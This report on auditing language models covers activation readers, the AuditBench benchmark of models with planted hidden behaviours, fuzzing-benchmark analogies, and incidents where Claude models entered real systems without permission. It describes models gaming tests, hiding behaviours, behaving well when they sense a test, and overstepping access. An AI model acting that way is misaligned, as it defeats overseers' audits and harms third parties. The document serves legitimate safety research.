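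The descriptions also depend on which layer the activations come from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that others had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions of activations from just before the middle layer mentioned these flaws even on general prompts, while descriptions from two-thirds of the way through did not. The model that wrote the descriptions had started as a copy of the misaligned model, which is encouraging because a developer may have no clean copy to start from.

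### Counting false alarms and misses

To measure a reader's errors, researchers need cases where they know the right answer and the nearby text doesn't reveal it, along with harmless cases that are otherwise similar. In Jakkli and colleagues' puzzles, with the model's own text left in place, the oracle reported missing information in 78% of incomplete cases and 59% of complete ones. Such a report therefore multiplied the odds that something was missing by only 78/59, or about 1.3.

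Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it could not complete and kept the cases where it made up the missing information without admitting it. Another model then looked for signs of this in the descriptions of the activations, such as a reference to "mock license records". It raised false alarms on only about 1% of transcripts without invented information. The detection rate varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the tool.

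Errors about a model's beliefs are harder to measure. To look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing tests. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions revealed such suspicions less often than the model's own writing did. The descriptions clearly missed some suspicions, partly because 50 points are a small sample of a long response. Describing every point would take too much computation for most long transcripts.

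The wording of a question can also affect an oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the options reversed. Averaging the two answers reduces any preference for the last option.

Experiments can supply the right answer for some questions about causes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. With only the transcript, three agents had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.82. None did better with tools that read activations, and one did worse with two of the tools. This is a serious objection to using these tools for everyday behaviour, but a weaker one when a model is hiding something, because its transcript may be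 misleading.

Repeating a question can reduce false alarms but increase misses. On the secret-word game, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they took ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases were left. The filter therefore discarded more than half of the right answers. It also cannot catch an error that the oracle makes consistently, such as answering "the number 10" to every sum.

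## AuditBench: searching models with planted behaviours

Many of the most informative tests of activation readers used models with a planted secret, because the testers then knew the right answer. AuditBench applies this idea to a large collection of models. It also compares tools that read or change activations with tools that use only a model's inputs and outputs, and the best results came from the latter.

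### Fourteen behaviours and an automated investigator

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models, all made from the chat model Llama 3.3 70B and each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some models constantly flatter the user. Others give researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback but treat everyone else normally. When a programming problem has no solution, some write code that produces the expected test results and present it as a real answer. Others invent citations about AI safety, and others slightly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

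The team planted each behaviour in two ways. It trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. It trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which evaluators had observed the behaviour, which was enough to make the models adopt it. The team also used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behaviour. Models trained with the more effective method were harder to audit.

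Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, acts as the investigator. It can give the audited model instructions and send it questions and follow-ups, and in most runs it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another language model checks whether any of them matches the correct description. The team ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 in total.

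The candidates in this search are the investigator's prompts, and the investigator uses the model's earlier answers to choose the next prompt. It has to recognise a finding without help, and only the grader can confirm it.

### The best tools varied the input

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Some of the extra tools helped a lot, and others made it less successful:

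| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of plain text instead of answering a question. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first few words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. None of these tools helped when the investigator had to write the inputs itself, but they became the three best tools when a second language model wrote many different inputs, ran the model on all of them and returned the results.

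This is fairly close to ordinary fuzzing, except that a language model writes the inputs and another reads all the outputs. It worked well for detecting praise of Anthropic's researchers, a behaviour that the investigator rarely found by chatting and that no internal tool helped it find. When the model had to write users' messages, it invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 audits of another.

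AuditBench tested five internal tools: two kinds of steering vector, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, and the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into tokens as if they came from the last layer. On the easiest group of models, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On two harder groups, they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points. The activation oracle and a steering vector based on confessions were the most useful, and each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

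The sparse autoencoder gave little benefit on any group, though it did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The autoencoder's features for regulation and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and successful audits rose from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. The investigator succeeded in 14 audits with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two input tools. The team had used this model and 11 others to refine the tools, so the example is weaker evidence than one from an unfamiliar model.

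The test may have underestimated sparse autoencoders. The features came from the model's activations on 50 general prompts, and a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances may not have affected those activations. The team also used an existing autoencoder for Llama, whose features were learned before the behaviours were planted. An autoencoder trained on each altered model, using more varied text, might have done better.

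### Results depend on how the behaviour got there

Text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents. This makes sense because the tool gets a model to write documents, and these models had learned from documents that described the behaviour. Earlier work on finetuning by Minder and colleagues had suggested that such models would be easy to read.

The advantage was much smaller on models trained on conversations. In the hardest group of these, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which kind of training best imitates the difficulty of auditing a future model, so they recommend testing every tool on models trained in several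 ways.

A newer study, *How to train your model organism* (2026), found similar unevenness with medical models. Model organisms are models with planted behaviour, in this case biases about race, age or gender. An auditing agent had to identify the biases. All three internal tools helped with race, but steering lowered the agent's score on age by 0.21. Among the models with a gender bias, a tool that reads activations revealed less of the bias in those that had kept more of the original model's conversational quality (a correlation of −0.40). This suggests that clumsy training could make a tool look better than it is. For race, however, the tool revealed more of the bias in models that were more accurate on medical questions.

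### Evidence that the investigator did not use

A tool can produce the right clue without improving the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Investigators often underused their tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion without a helper, the investigator never tried it. Investigators with prefilling often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. A helper model avoids this problem by producing many varied inputs, whether or not the investigator thinks of them.

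Investigators also had trouble telling useful evidence from misleading evidence. Honesty steering, which adds a vector meant to make answers more honest, often made models falsely claim to be misaligned. Investigators noticed that the steered and ordinary answers differed, then spent their effort on the false claims. Their success rate fell by 13 percentage points, even though they could still use ordinary chat.

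This is a practical case of the oracle problem. The tool produced unusual outputs but did not show which confessions were true. The investigator had to check each confession by talking to the model, and every false alarm took time away from better ideas.

The summaries of earlier conversations caused a similar problem. They came from Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated situations, many of which give it an opportunity for sabotage. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those that didn't. Half of the investigators that read them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which investigators almost never raised otherwise. The summaries did help with some behaviours. With Petri, investigators identified a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 of 64 without it.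 But they identified a strong concern about animal welfare less often with Petri, in 37 of 64 audits compared with 60 of 64 without it.

Investigators sometimes had good evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis from it. For the model that cheats on impossible programming problems, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested whether the model was writing code to fit the expected results. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator took it for an attempt to please the user.

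To save time, the team had refined its tools using quicker tests of whether a tool's output was informative about the true behaviour. Someone who already knows that a model cheats at programming can easily see why a feature for programming problems matters, but the investigator has to choose among all the things such a feature might mean. Some of the gap therefore comes from scoring the tool with knowledge that the investigator lacks. A more capable investigator would probably narrow the gap, and models far more capable than Haiku 4.5 are now available.

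### The grader knows the answer

AuditBench's success rates depend on a grader that a real auditor does not have. If nine of the ten guesses are wrong but the other, "invents citations about AI safety", is correct, the grader marks the audit as a success. A real auditor would still have to work out which guesses to believe.

AuditBench also doesn't test whether the investigator can recognise a model with no planted behaviour. All 56 models have one, and the investigator has to make guesses about it at the end of every audit. The success rates therefore measure how often it finds a planted behaviour, not how often it would report one that isn't there. To estimate that, researchers would need to audit models without planted behaviours and let the investigator answer that it found nothing. Even then, an unexpected report might be correct, because the original Llama has quirks of its own.

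An audit that finds nothing is much more reassuring if its detection rate is high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 86.6% of such behaviours, the best rate for text completion on any group, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.5%. If it detects 22.2%, the average for the hardest group, the chance is still about 8%. Both detection rates are somewhat generous because they count a behaviour as detected if it appears anywhere among ten guesses.

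A more basic limit is that a benchmark of planted behaviours cannot contain a danger that nobody has thought of, because researchers must think of each behaviour before they can plant it. AuditBench does test a search without a named target, since the investigator does not know what to look for. But several of its 14 behaviours, such as flattery and inventing citations, are well-known faults of chat models, and an investigator might guess them even after a poor search.

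Running each audit 16 times reduces the effect of luck on the result for a particular model. But AuditBench still has only 14 behaviours, which is a small sample for predicting how well a tool will do on a new one.

### What happened with inserted bugs

Software testers have more experience with this sort of benchmark. In 2016, researchers introduced LAVA, a tool that inserts bugs into existing programs so that others can compare fuzzers. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022), LAVA runs a program on a sample file and looks for bytes that have little effect on what the program does. It then adds code somewhere along the path the program took, and this code corrupts memory if those bytes have a particular value.

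In the simplest version, the value is a single 32-bit number, so a random guess has about one chance in four billion of matching it. But the number also appears in the program, and a tester can copy all such numbers into a list for the fuzzer to try. In one set of experiments by Bundt and colleagues, AFL found 15 of 861 inserted bugs without the list and 655 with it. Few natural bugs depend on a number that a tester can copy from the program. Text completion on document-trained models may work partly through a similar shortcut, because it brings out the material that the team used to plant the behaviour.

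The LAVA-M benchmark, which consists of four small programs with 2,265 inserted bugs, soon became popular. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) counted five fuzzers evaluated on it within two years, but warned that the bugs might not be realistic enough. LAVA's creators agreed that much of the remaining work was to make them more realistic.

A benchmark with unrealistic bugs could still be useful if the fuzzers that did well on it also did well on natural bugs. In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) ran seven fuzzers on LAVA-M and on their own benchmark, which they made by putting real bugs back into the programs they came from. On LAVA-M, over ten one-day runs, AFL++ found 936 bugs, honggfuzz found 825 and MOPT-AFL found three. On the real bugs, AFL++ was no better than the original AFL in most programs. Honggfuzz again did well, but MOPT-AFL was the most successful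 over seven days, triggering 11 bugs that honggfuzz missed.

The LAVA-M scores had some value, but anyone who relied on them would have rejected the fuzzer that did best in the longer test. AFL++ and honggfuzz scored well largely because they could match special numbers, which matters much less for most natural bugs.

Bundt and colleagues compared inserted and natural bugs in the same programs. They ran eight fuzzers for a total of more than 83 CPU-years. The fuzzers found many inserted bugs but none of the 50 or more previously reported natural bugs.

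The test was not quite fair. The team had not used AddressSanitizer because inserted bugs crash a program without it, but it was needed to detect most of the natural bugs. Seventeen natural bugs, possibly including some of those, were in code that runs only with command-line options the experiment did not use. In a later experiment, improved versions of two fuzzers occasionally found three of the four natural bugs in one program.

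The inserted and natural bugs still differed in location. In the three programs where the team compared them, 172 of 204 inserted bugs were at most one step away from code fuzzers usually reached within an hour. LAVA puts bugs there because it needs a known path to them. Two natural bugs the team examined closely were at least two functions away from that code. Years of earlier fuzzing had probably removed the easier natural bugs.

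Developers of language models also fix the faults that are easiest to find, so those that remain in a released model may be harder to find than the ones in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues give another reason to expect this. Narrow extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal state, whereas a behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely.

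Magma's scoring method would also be useful for audits. It counts a bug as *reached* when the program runs the faulty code, *triggered* when the conditions for the fault are met, and *detected* when the fuzzer identifies the fault. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that three fuzzers between them reached 77 of the current benchmark's 127 bugs in a day and triggered 43. Small checks added beside each bug record when it is reached or triggered, even where the fuzzer has no suitable oracle. For example, one bug in an image library gives two different sizes for the same colour table, which Magma can record but no ordinary sanitizer would report.

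AuditBench's grader has the same advantage as those checks. A benchmark could separate the stages of an audit by recording whether the model showed the planted behaviour, whether a tool revealed evidence of it, and whether the investigator drew the right conclusion. A tester would then know whether to improve the inputs, the tool or the investigator.

### A bug does not know about the test

The bugs that Bundt and colleagues' fuzzers missed were in code that was hard to reach, or had no effect that the fuzzers checked for. An ordinary bug may be hard to find, as Heartbleed was, but its behaviour does not depend on whether anyone is looking for it. The string that crashed csh, for example, would do so whether a fuzzer generated it or a person typed it.

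A language model can respond to signs that it is being tested. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

This can make a long search much less reassuring. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every thousand ordinary conversations. If the tests are like ordinary conversations, 3,000 tests have about a 95% chance of triggering the behaviour at least once. But if the model recognises 99% of the tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls to about 3%. A tester would need 300,000 tests to get back to 95%, and would not know that without a good estimate of how often the model recognises a test.

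The models in AuditBench conceal much less than that. They avoid describing their planted behaviours but still show them. The investigator could reliably identify flattery and self-promotion from ordinary answers. Some of the 14 behaviours appear only in certain situations, but none consists of behaving well whenever an audit seems to be under way.

Concealment of this kind is a good reason to keep working on internal tools, despite their poor results in AuditBench. Text completion and user sampling work only if the model produces revealing text. A model that recognised the method might not produce any, but its activations might still contain evidence. However, a model might also recognise the use of internal tools. Fornasiere and colleagues showed that models can detect noise in their activations, and even a method that only reads activations can depend on prompts that look like a test.

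### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

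Finding the incidents afterwards was difficult too. In July, Anthropic announced three that it had found by using AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. The company came across these in August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident from January. In Magma's terms, the fault had been triggered months before anyone detected it.

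The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

Finding four out of four is encouraging, but a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search. But unauthorised access to a real computer is much easier to verify than a hidden motive, so such an incident is unlikely to remain ambiguous once someone has found the transcript.

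Anthropic has since added tests aimed directly at this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. This is sensible, like adding a test for every bug a fuzzer finds, but it extends the list of tests only after a problem has been found. Other audits of unplanted behaviour also begin with people's ideas of what might go wrong. In one described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers think of situations in which an AI agent's failure could do harm, simulate them with Petri, and examine the results by hand. The researchers choose the situations, though the exact failures may surprise them.

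Anthropic's August risk report gave four arguments that a model was very unlikely to have severe, general misalignment in its behaviour that the company did not know about. One of these arguments was based on the company's alignment assessment. For misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, the report claimed only that the expected harm was low. It concluded that the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

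Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

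The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not audit the models themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. A more thorough investigation might have raised or lowered their confidence in the company's methods. Their main reason for accepting that the risk was low will weaken as models become more capable, even if audits continue to find nothing.
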